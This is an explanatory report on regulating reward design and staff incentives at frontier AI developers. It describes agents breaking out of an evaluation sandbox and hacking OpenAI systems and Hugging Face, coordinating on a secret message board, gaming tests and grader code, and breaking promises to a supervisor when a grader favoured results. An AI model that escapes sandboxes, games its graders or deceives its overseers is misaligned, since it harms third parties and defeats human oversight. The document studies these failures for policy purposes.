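# Regulating Reward and Training-Objective Design in Frontier AI

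## Rewards for models, rewards for people, and the case for regulating them

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each uses two systems of reward. In training, software scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Salaries, bonuses, shares and targets influence the people who decide what to train and when to release it. Either system can favour gambles whose gains go to whoever takes them and whose worst losses fall on others. Governments have tried to regulate how bankers are rewarded since the 2008 financial crisis. Proposals to regulate the rewards used in training, or to apply the banking rules to AI companies, are newer and less tested.

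### How a test score changes a model

A large language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) sorts this further training into three kinds: imitating worked examples, satisfying a judge that learned from people's preferences, and satisfying a program such as a software test. The third kind is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and changes accordingly. The score is the training reward, and the grader is the program, model or person that assigns it.

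A coding agent is a model that runs commands and edits files over many steps. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists what the data company Scale AI assembled for each task used to train one. Each task has a report of a bug or missing feature from a real open-source project, a complete copy of the project's code, a working environment to run it in, and a set of tests. Some tests check that the reported problem is fixed, and others check that whatever worked before still works.

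Suppose a model has to fix a calendar program that miscounts leap years. It searches the files, runs the program, rewrites a function and stops. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next at Amazon. The training software extracts the patch (the list of changes to the code), applies it to a clean copy of the project in a separate sandbox (an isolated environment for running code), and runs the tests there. The score can be all-or-nothing. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, gives its coding agent 1.0 if every test passes and 0.0 otherwise.

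In the set-up that *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes, the model never receives the reference solution or the held-out tests. The reward depends only on the model's patch, which is replayed under tests that the evaluators control. This stops the model from earning the reward by altering the tests, but a careful diagnosis and a lucky guess can both receive the full reward. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticize pass/fail scores because they do not separate attempts of very different debugging quality.

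The last step changes the model. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation, the model attempts the same task several times and the training software, as *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) summarises it, normalises the rewards within the group. For attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the size and direction of the change depend on

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

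If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the steps in the two passing attempts more probable and the steps in the six failing ones less probable. A needless or risky command in a passing attempt gets the same +1.73 as the line that fixed the bug. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

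This kind of training works when repeated over many tasks. Da and colleagues used a simpler update, built on pairs of passing and failing attempts, and gave the model hints on tasks that it had first failed. With 817 training environments, they raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, from 9.4% to 22.4%. Production training is far larger. Amazon's system created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. No staff could read every attempt at that rate, so the model is trained on the grader's mistakes along with its correct verdicts. Yan and colleagues found such mistakes when they examined 500 known-good patches. Fifteen received different verdicts under different running conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outbound network access.

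### Reward, objective, instructions and learned goal

People say loosely that a model "wants" a high score, or that a company "told" it to pass the tests. These phrases conflate four separate things, and a rule covering one may not cover the others.

The training reward is the 1 or 0 from the tests. The training objective is the quantity that training actually adjusts the model to increase, and it can contain more than the reward. Da and colleagues write it as

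*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [ π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*) ].

Here *r* is the reward for response *y* to task *x*, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model being trained gives that response, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the probability that an earlier version of the model gives it. The weight β sets the penalty for drifting from that earlier version. The *Rufus-Air* team set β to zero for most of one coding stage. Two developers with the same grader can therefore train models towards different objectives, and an inspector who asked only for the graders would miss the difference.

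Instructions come after training. A customer who types "fix this bug and leave the payment records alone" adds text to the model's input but does not change its weights. Whether the model complies depends on how it was trained.

The learned goal is the one a model has after training, and it can differ from everything above. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known toy case in which an agent in a video game was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. The coin was usually at the end of the level. When experimenters moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end of the level anyway. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In goal misspecification, the reward itself fails to capture what the designers wanted. *Scheming AIs* (2023) further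 distinguishes the specified goal (getting gold coins, say) from the reward process that counts the coins and updates the weights; a model could in principle aim at either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) stresses that a simple optimisation algorithm, not the model, selects among these possibilities, and that it favours goals associated with low training error, whether or not they are desirable.

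Researchers disagree about whether models will learn to pursue the score itself. Bengio and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent would conclude that it can earn more reward by seizing control of the reward mechanism than by doing the tasks. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues instead that reward reinforces habits of thought in a network, and that the resulting agent will not come to value the reward signal primarily for its own sake. The dispute is open, but a regulator need not settle it, because on either view the score shapes the model's behavior and the grader's code alone does not reveal what the model has learned.

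### The rewards of the people who build models

A salary stays the same whether a launch goes well or badly, while incentive pay varies with results. A bonus might depend on a release date or a benchmark score, and shares gain value as the company does. Staff can also feel pressure to meet launch targets with no money attached, because promotion and standing may depend on them. Investors add further pressure because the price they pay for shares already assumes growth.

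Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before selling shares to the public, with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI into 2029. It has plenty of cash, $131 billion by the count in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), but it is under pressure from competition and from commitments that only make sense if growth continues. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as claiming in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI systems to improve AI systems, and that any slowdown has to happen across the industry.

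Pay works because employees anticipate it. They know the bonus scheme in advance, can weigh it against conscience or the fear of prosecution, and can resign. A training reward comes after the model acts and works by changing the model. This difference limits which remedies for bad pay schemes can be applied to models. A regulator can make an executive repay a bonus, but a model has nothing to repay, and undoing the effect of a bad training reward requires more training.

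Rewards for people can affect rewards for models, because people choose the graders. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, suggest that a company's strategic decisions about deploying algorithms amount to "human-driven RL", with people in place of the learning software. If a team's bonus depends on a benchmark score, the team has a reason to keep any grader that raises the score and to put off the slow work of finding out what else that grader rewards.

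### The problem they share

A reward has to be tied to something measurable, which is usually a proxy for what somebody wants. The University of Bonn (2023) describes a city where rat catchers were paid for every rat tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, presumably left alive to breed, and some people set up rat farms. The researchers add that a proxy need not become useless when people optimize for it, and much of their work concerns what limits how far a proxy drifts from the goal.

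Training produces the same drift. When the *Rufus-Air* developers gave credit for optional as well as required content, the model wrote long, redundant answers to cover as many scoring items as possible. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high training reward in a way its designers did not intend. Part of the problem is that a reward often mixes people's actual ends with their beliefs about how to reach them, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

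A poor proxy becomes dangerous when it leaves out rare, large losses that fall on other people. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an early release has a 99% chance of earning a company $10 million and a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage, of which the company could pay at most $500 million before going bankrupt. The company's expected result, in millions of dollars, is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = +4.9. For everyone together, it is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 5,000 = −40.1. The difference of $45 million is the expected external harm, meaning harm to people other than the decision-maker and the firm's owners. An employee who gets a bonus for the release and bears none of the loss gains in either case.

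A limit on what a developer can pay is a realistic assumption. Citing The Wall Street Journal, International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic warned of damages so large that it could not get insurance to cover them. Developers do bear some of the loss in other ways. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. That gives each company a reason to be cautious, but a weakened one, because companies share the consequences of one another's accidents.

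The coding agent is scored in a similar way. In Amazon's system, a patch scores zero if it fails the tests or if the software cannot apply it. Because scores can't go below zero, a harmless failure gets the same score as one that wipes a database, unless somebody has written a test for the database. If stopping also scores zero, any action with some chance of passing has a higher expected score than stopping.

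### "Inappropriate risks" as a borrowed phrase

The phrase comes from Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010. The section, codified as *Enhanced compensation structure reporting*, directs federal regulators to prohibit incentive pay that encourages "inappropriate risks" at banks, broker-dealers, credit unions and similar institutions. The Federal Housing Finance Agency's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* sets out a rule that four agencies have proposed to implement the section.

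Section 956 covers financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets, so applying it to AI developers is an imperfect analogy. The financial loss it mentions is the institution's own, whereas most worries about AI concern losses to everyone else. Applying its language to training rewards is a further stretch, because a grader does not pay anyone.

### Four points at which a regulator can act

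The mildest step is to require disclosure. For pay, Section 956 requires institutions to report how their incentive schemes work, but not what any individual earns. For AI systems, Gilbert and colleagues propose Reward Reports, in which designers state what feedback a system uses, which performance metrics they considered, why they chose the ones they did, and when they will revise the report. They argue that in reinforcement learning the risk enters when designers specify the task, so a check on finished outputs comes late. However, disclosure changes little unless someone competent reads the report and has the power to act on it.

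A regulator can go further and forbid certain objectives, as Section 956 does with certain kinds of pay. A law might bar developers from training a chatbot to maximise the hours people spend with it, or from training a highly capable agent to maximise reward over long periods. Such a law would be hard to write for the same reason that rewards are hard to design. Bengio and colleagues observe that a foolproof description of unacceptable behaviour could require spelling out an exponentially large number of cases, and they compare reward hacking to the way corporations find gaps in tax law. A developer banned from using one objective could train on a close substitute.

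Conditions on training govern how the training runs but let the developer choose the objective. Some possible conditions are already engineering practice. Before training starts, Amazon's software checks that each task's known-good patch passes the tests and that an empty patch fails them. The check caught two tasks in which doing nothing would have earned the full reward, and it takes between 0.06 and 0.14 hours of container time per task. A rule could make such checks compulsory at little expense. They find broken tests, but they would miss a test that works perfectly while measuring the wrong thing.

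The remaining approach changes what decision-makers gain and lose, and leaves training alone. Its tools include deferral (paying part of a bonus years after the award), clawback (recovering pay that someone has already received) and liability for damage. In the invented example above, the early release stops being worthwhile for the company once it must pay for more than $990 million of the possible damage, because 0.01 × $990 million equals the expected gain of $9.9 million. The regulator does not need to understand graders, because the people who do understand them now have a reason to fix them. But the approach works only if someone can trace the harm to a decision, and if the company or its executives have enough money left to pay.

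## How training rewards teach models to take risks

A coding agent sometimes gets a task it cannot finish within its permissions. It can stop and report the problem, or it can try something forbidden. Training favours whichever earns more reward on average, and a grader that scores only the finished result gives an honest report zero.

### A task with no permitted solution

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can complete a task only by using a password that it has no permission to use. The forbidden attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.3, and the grader detects it with probability *q* = 0.5. An undetected success earns 1 and an undetected failure earns nothing. Detection cancels the reward and costs a penalty *S*. Stopping earns *c*, the credit for stopping. The expected reward for the attempt is

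*p*(1 − *q*) − *qS* = 0.15 − 0.5*S*.

With no penalty and no credit for stopping, the attempt is worth 0.15 and stopping is worth 0. A penalty above 0.3 makes the attempt worth less than 0, so stopping scores better. A credit above 0.15 for stopping has the same effect without any penalty. Smaller amounts of each can be combined, because stopping scores better whenever *c* + *qS* is greater than *p*(1 − *q*). With a penalty of 0.2, a credit of just over 0.05 is enough.

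This difference changes the model through the group calculation described in the previous section. Suppose the model tries the task 40 times, using the password in 20 attempts and stopping in the other 20. On average, three of the forbidden attempts earn 1 and the other 37 attempts earn 0. The mean is 0.075 and the standard deviation is about 0.26, so the three successes get +3.5 and the other attempts get −0.28. The 20 forbidden attempts therefore average +0.28, compared with −0.28 for stopping, so training makes the model less likely to stop. This can happen without the model having a plan or knowing that a grader exists.

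The example assumes that no permitted solution exists, that the model gets one try, and that the grader recognises every honest stop and catches failed and successful attempts equally often. It also keeps the probabilities of success and of getting caught fixed, although a more capable model would probably succeed more often and might be harder to catch. The formula leaves out harm to other people.

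Penalties and credit for stopping respond very differently when detection gets worse:

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed (no credit for stopping) | Credit for stopping must exceed (no penalty) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 2.70 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 29.70 | 0.297 |

The necessary penalty grows without limit, while the necessary credit never exceeds 0.3, the chance that the attempt succeeds. But credit for stopping can also discourage honest work. If a task does have a permitted solution, and the model finds it one time in five, a credit above 0.2 makes giving up score better on average than looking for the solution. Developers want models that persist with hard problems, which gives them a reason not to reward stopping. To reward it without teaching models to give up, a developer would need a way to check that the model had a good reason to stop.

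### The Hugging Face incident

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test with the same structure, which OpenAI ran on its own models in July 2026. The test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, measures how well an agent can attack software. The agent has to exploit a particular vulnerability and submit the secret string, or flag, that a successful attack reveals. Agents went outside the test and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained some private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200. OpenAI had put them in separate sandboxes, but they shared an unauthorised message board.

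OpenAI's grader gave credit for a correct flag and none to an agent that stopped and reported that it couldn't find one. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, point out that the worst sanction the agents anticipated was disqualification, which could take away at most the credit for the task, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse than stopping. In the terms of the example above, *S* and *c* were both zero. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, but this part of its analysis relies on little more than the scoring rule.

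The incident is consistent with the idea that training rewards teach models to take risks. Before it, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning. The 93% may partly reflect time, since an agent that solves its task quickly has little reason to look for help. The tasks that no model had solved may also still be solvable.

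This explanation has a gap because ExploitGym was an evaluation, so the score of zero for stopping in July measured the models without training them. If the agents learned this behaviour from reward, they learned it earlier. OpenAI's retrospective review found that during one of the training runs behind the model most responsible for the incident, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and probed the limits of their tools. One agent, which had to recreate a software package, found a hole in the testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. OpenAI says that training reinforced this kind of behaviour and that this "may have contributed" to the July incident.

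That claim has had little outside scrutiny. OpenAI brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. The training runs had begun in May and June, so the account of what those runs reinforced comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

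Most of the agents in the incident kept attacking after they had the right answer. Greenblatt reports that within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Some had read the public paper on the benchmark, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended vulnerability to find the flag. OpenAI's internal grader had no such check, and the extra attacks did not improve the agents' scores.

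Reading the reward code may not let a regulator predict how a model will behave. The agents were responding to a grader they had read about, which was different from the one OpenAI was using. An inspector who read OpenAI's grader in June would have seen that any correct flag earned full credit, and would have had no reason to expect several days of further attacks.

### Were the tasks at fault?

A rival explanation, supported by good evidence, is that the problem lies in the training environments (the tasks, files and tools that surround the model), not the reward. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in training on May 8 had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The environment blocked internet access, so the agent could not open the files, and OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent spent a long time looking for a way around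 the block and tried to get internet access by compromising one of the few tools it had. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Notes like this grew into the first message board.

On this view, rewarding finished work is sensible, and OpenAI should have made sure the work was possible. The leaky testing interface was also a fault in the environment. If broken tasks are the whole problem, a regulator should require developers to test their tasks and should not regulate reward design.

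But the example shows why the environment and the reward rule both matter. The environment determines whether a permitted solution exists and influences how often a forbidden attempt succeeds or gets caught. The reward rule sets *S* and *c*. If the spreadsheet task had given a large enough reward for reporting a missing file, the same broken environment would have taught the model to report missing files. And if every task were solvable and every test were secure, a reward of zero for stopping would do much less damage.

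Developers are unlikely to meet that second condition. OpenAI says that some ExploitGym tasks may have no known solution, and nobody can easily confirm that a problem is solvable when no model has solved it. Amazon runs a known-good answer through the tests before training, but this automatic check would probably have missed the flaw in the spreadsheet task, because a finished spreadsheet could pass every test even though an agent without internet access had no way to produce it.

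The environment explanation also has to cover what the model learns from bad tasks. Repairing the tasks would mostly solve the problem if they taught only a few specific tricks. Anything more general that they taught would also affect the model's behavior in environments that work properly.

### Experiments on following the grader

Researchers had evidence of a more general problem before the incident. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that reasoning models trained on coding tasks sometimes stated in their reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts) that they intended to cheat. That November, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that rewarding a model for hacking its tests could increase misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Later work built on both results, including *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive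 Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

The team wanted to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can reward hack without reward-seeking. For example, it might always skip difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader at all. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model might behave impeccably if it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the model's behaviour looks the same as a well-intentioned model's. Reasoning traces help, but a model can act on a belief that it never writes down.

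So the researchers changed the beliefs. They generated about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, about a fictional world in which OpenAI's code grader rewards one programming style. They generated a similar number in which users prefer the opposite style, and trained a copy of the model on both sets. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The styles were trivial on purpose, such as two equivalent ways of building a list in Python. For a style *f*, with the opposing style written as not-*f*, the measure is

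gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and users prefer not-*f* − rate of *f* when the grader prefers not-*f* and users prefer *f*.

The gap is near zero if beliefs about the grader and users make no difference, and 100 percentage points if each copy always follows the grader in its own fictional world. The grader and users must want conflicting things because, in preliminary experiments with a single preference, models sometimes inferred that other people wanted the same thing, so a change in style could have been an attempt to please anyone.

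To test the method on models with known aims, the researchers first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified all three correctly on short Python tasks. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to that version's weak training and the original model's existing lean towards the grader. The result is still a reason to trust changes in the gap more than its absolute size.

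The researchers then tested four snapshots from a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed much less when two of the others were set against each other, which suggests that training had increased the influence of the grader in particular. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and uncertain on a set of more realistic agentic tasks, and the researchers do not know why.

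A second experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and was then given a task it could complete only with that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues found that the gap between the two sets widened similarly on a test in which the model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports.

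The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so believing that the grader wanted results did little to make it less honest. Believing that the grader wanted honesty had the large effect. This could be good news, because it means that honesty responds to rewards. But it also means that much of the model's honesty depended on how it expected to be graded, and might disappear if the model concluded that nobody was checking.

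Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks that deliberately let them edit the tests used to score them, and both learned to do so. Højmark's team then measured the gap on ordinary Python tasks, where nothing in the fictional documents mentioned editing tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. For the trained version of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Bad environments can therefore cause the problem, as the faulty-environment explanation says, but repairing them after training would not undo the change in the model.

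The evidence has limits. The o3 findings come from one training run by one company, and the snapshots tested had not had the safety training OpenAI later gave o3. Most of the tasks were short, and training a model on fictional documents might change more than the intended belief. But similar signs have appeared in Anthropic's models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, cites Anthropic's finding of internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. It adds that grader awareness is not the same as reward-seeking, because a model could represent the grader and ignore it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

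### If reward is not the goal

The main objection to regulating training rewards builds on the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. If reward shapes a model without becoming its goal, a regulator who corrects the reward may not correct the behaviour. Two examples support this objection by showing that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns. The coin-collecting agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, and similar training left one of Redwood's two models far more sensitive to the grader than the other.

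Højmark and colleagues accept the first half of the argument, since their definition explicitly allows for models that earn high rewards without any concept of reward. But the second half does not follow. In the example with 40 attempts, training made the forbidden act more common, and that result did not depend on any assumption about the model's goals. A habit of forcing a way through blocked tasks is dangerous whether or not the model cares about its score, and it would be less likely to form if training had rewarded stopping. The same is true of milder habits, such as the flattery that a chatbot can learn from users' approval.

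A regulator can't certify a model by certifying its reward; someone still has to test how the trained model behaves. Training on a good reward can still produce bad habits, and a model can keep a habit after the reward that created it is gone.

If a model does pursue the grader's approval, changing the reward may change its behaviour quickly, as the fall from 87% to 9% suggests, but only where the model expects that reward to apply. Further training might teach it which behaviour each setting rewards without changing its underlying preferences. Højmark's team cites an earlier experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which training against deceptive behaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. The team's method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as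 avoiding modification. The second kind would have no reason to keep behaving well once graders lost their power over it.

On both accounts, regulating rewards is insufficient but still worthwhile, because it influences which habits form and what a reward-seeking model will do under supervision.

### Objectives that count only outcomes

So far the forbidden attempt has succeeded three times in ten. As models improve, that rate should rise, and a wider variety of forbidden methods should become available. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the extreme case of an agent capable enough to find the best strategy for whatever objective it has. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about. A grader that only runs tests on a finished patch uses this kind of objective.

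One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The designers reward it for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent acting at random would almost certainly not do this damage, because it couldn't get a code change accepted.

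The definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. The first is the best that people can expect from an agent that knows nothing about the world or their preferences, which for the grid is roughly the value of carrying on as before. The second is what they can expect when a highly capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to their preferences, which is assumed to be close to zero. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold *V*† between the two.

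The proof depends on four main conditions. The agent knows its environment and maximises its objective. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about that environment. Knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. And knowing which outcomes are reachable reveals nothing about which are good. Under these conditions, an objective that avoids catastrophe must contain at least this much information about what people want:

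information ≥ (1/α) × *D*(*V*†, *V*₀).

Here α is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. *V*₀ is the expected value from maximising an unrelated objective, plus half a standard deviation. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, and it grows as *V*₀ shrinks towards zero. Roughly, *D* reflects how hard it is to identify one good outcome. The factor 1/α appears because most outcomes turn out to be unreachable, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

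How alarming the bound is depends on the values used. With *V*† = 0.5, *V*₀ = 0.01 and α of one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is far less than the data developers already use in training. Marklund and colleagues believe the true figures are vastly more extreme. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem doesn't establish these estimates, which are judgments about the world.

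The third condition is also unrealistic, because someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. The paper relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups, with identical values within each group and unrelated values across groups. The bound keeps the same form, but the paper leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation for later work.

A further, more encouraging theorem shows that if the designer limits how hard the agent optimises, even an objective containing very little information can produce better results than carrying on as before. Developers already do something similar when they penalise a model for drifting from an earlier version, or stop training early. However, these limits also restrict how useful the model can become. The paper suggests that updating the objective as the agent works might reduce the danger without the same loss of usefulness, but does not prove it.

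The first condition raises the dispute about reward and goals again. Developers usually freeze a model's weights after training and then release it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen model isn't explicitly maximising anything, but they leave open whether it might act as though it were. The late o3 snapshot came close to acting this way when it kept or broke a promise depending on which it predicted the grader would favour, but this was on a short coding task, which is very different from running an electricity grid.

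## How pay, equity and competition push developers to take risks

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and can release a model early. There is a 90% chance that the release adds $20 billion to the company's value, and a 10% chance that it causes $500 billion of damage. The company is liable for the damage but cannot pay more than it is worth. With these invented numbers, the results in billions of dollars are:

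| | Release goes well (90%) | Release goes badly (10%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | +20 | −500 | −32 |
| The company's owners | +20 | −100 | +8 |
| Holders of options struck at today's value | +20 | 0 | +18 |
| Staff on fixed salaries | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, the strike price. If the strike price is today's price, the holder gains as much as a shareholder when the price rises and can leave the option unused when it falls. The options row is scaled as if the options covered the whole company, so someone with options on 0.01% of it would expect to gain $1.8 million. That row leaves out what the options might have earned later if the company had carried on as before. The salary row assumes that staff could easily find other jobs.

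The owners and the public differ by $40 billion, which is the expected external harm.

### What each remedy changes

Replacing options with shares lowers the employee's expected gain from 18 to 8. A holding period can matter even more. If the damage takes a year to appear, an employee who sells straight after the launch gains 20 whatever happens later. If she has to keep the shares until the damage would have appeared, her expected gain falls back to 8. But both remedies only give her the same interests as the owners, who want the early release.

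The owners would refuse if they had more than $180 billion to lose, because a 10% chance of losing that much would outweigh the expected gain of $18 billion. They would also refuse if permission to release cost more than about $8.9 billion in advance. If safety work cut the chance of disaster below about 3.8%, the release would be worth making for everyone.

### Why closer ties to shareholders can increase risk

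Bebchuk and Spamann (2009), in *Regulating Bankers' Pay*, made a similar argument about banks after the financial crisis. Their example is a bank with $100 of assets, funded by $90 from depositors, $4 from other lenders and $6 from its only shareholder, a holding company. The holding company raised its $6 by borrowing $2 and selling $4 of its own shares, some of which the bank's manager holds. The possible gains on those shares have no limit, but the shares become worthless once the bank has lost $4, and any further loss falls on lenders, depositors or the government that guarantees the deposits.

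A bet with equal chances of gaining $10 and losing $12 costs everyone together $1 on average, but the holding company's shareholders expect to make $3 from it. A manager on a flat salary has no financial reason to take this bet, while a manager with shares does.

The US government's early reforms moved pay in that direction. Congress and the Treasury encouraged rescued banks to pay executives in restricted shares, which they can't sell straight away, and to give shareholders an advisory vote on pay. Bebchuk and Spamann warned that this could be counterproductive, because shareholders might benefit from risks that hurt the government. They added that a fall in the share price makes the problem worse. Likewise, if the value of the developer above drops to $30 billion, its owners' expected gain from the early release rises from $8 billion to $15 billion, so a struggling company has more reason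 to take the risk.

Short-term pay is a separate problem that can also hurt shareholders. In *Testimony of Professor Lucian A. Bebchuk*, Bebchuk (2012) told a US Senate subcommittee about Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives took about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman, while long-term shareholders lost most of their money. Holding periods for executives' shares address this kind of loss. To address losses that also fall on people other than shareholders, Bebchuk proposes tying pay to the combined value of a bank's shares and bonds.

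Some evidence suggests that debt-like pay makes banks more cautious. *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (Van Bekkum, 2013) found that US banks whose top officers held more debt-like pay at the end of 2006 had less volatile shares and a lower risk of financial distress in 2007–2009. But cautious banks may have chosen that kind of pay, so the correlation does not prove that the pay made them cautious.

Tying managers' pay to bonds as well as shares is a weaker remedy for an AI developer, because most of the damage from a disaster would fall on people who own neither. Suppose the company in the table also owes $50 billion to bondholders, who would lose all of it in a disaster. The shares and bonds together would still have an expected gain of $3 billion (18 − 15), so a manager whose pay follows both would still favour the release.

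### Equity and share sales at OpenAI

OpenAI advertises salaries above $500,000 for some technical roles and grants equity at a higher rate than other major technology companies, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. Greg Brockman, its president, testified in court that his stake was worth about $30 billion. If a delayed release reduced the company's value by 1%, his stake would lose about $300 million on paper.

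Equity usually vests, meaning that employees come to own it in stages. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* describes a common arrangement at technology companies in which staff get nothing until they have worked for a year, then a quarter of the award, then the rest over three more years. Under this arrangement, someone who resigns over a safety concern after 11 months gets none of the award. OpenAI's own terms may differ.

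How closely this equity resembles the options in the table depends on its age. An old option with a very low strike price behaves much like a share. If its strike price corresponds to a company value of $10 billion, its holder loses 90 when the early release goes badly, and expects to gain 9 overall. The OpenAI employees who have held shares longest have seen them rise more than a hundredfold in value, so they have a lot to lose and a reason to be careful for as long as they have to keep the shares.

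OpenAI's staff have had several chances to sell their shares. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) lists sales of $1.5 billion in November 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in 2026, when OpenAI bought the shares with its own money. The company's valuation rose from $157 billion to $500 billion and then $852 billion. In the October sale, about 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. OpenAI had tripled that maximum at investors' request. Staff at other developers have sold shares too. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) puts the total for OpenAI and Anthropic together at $14 billion.

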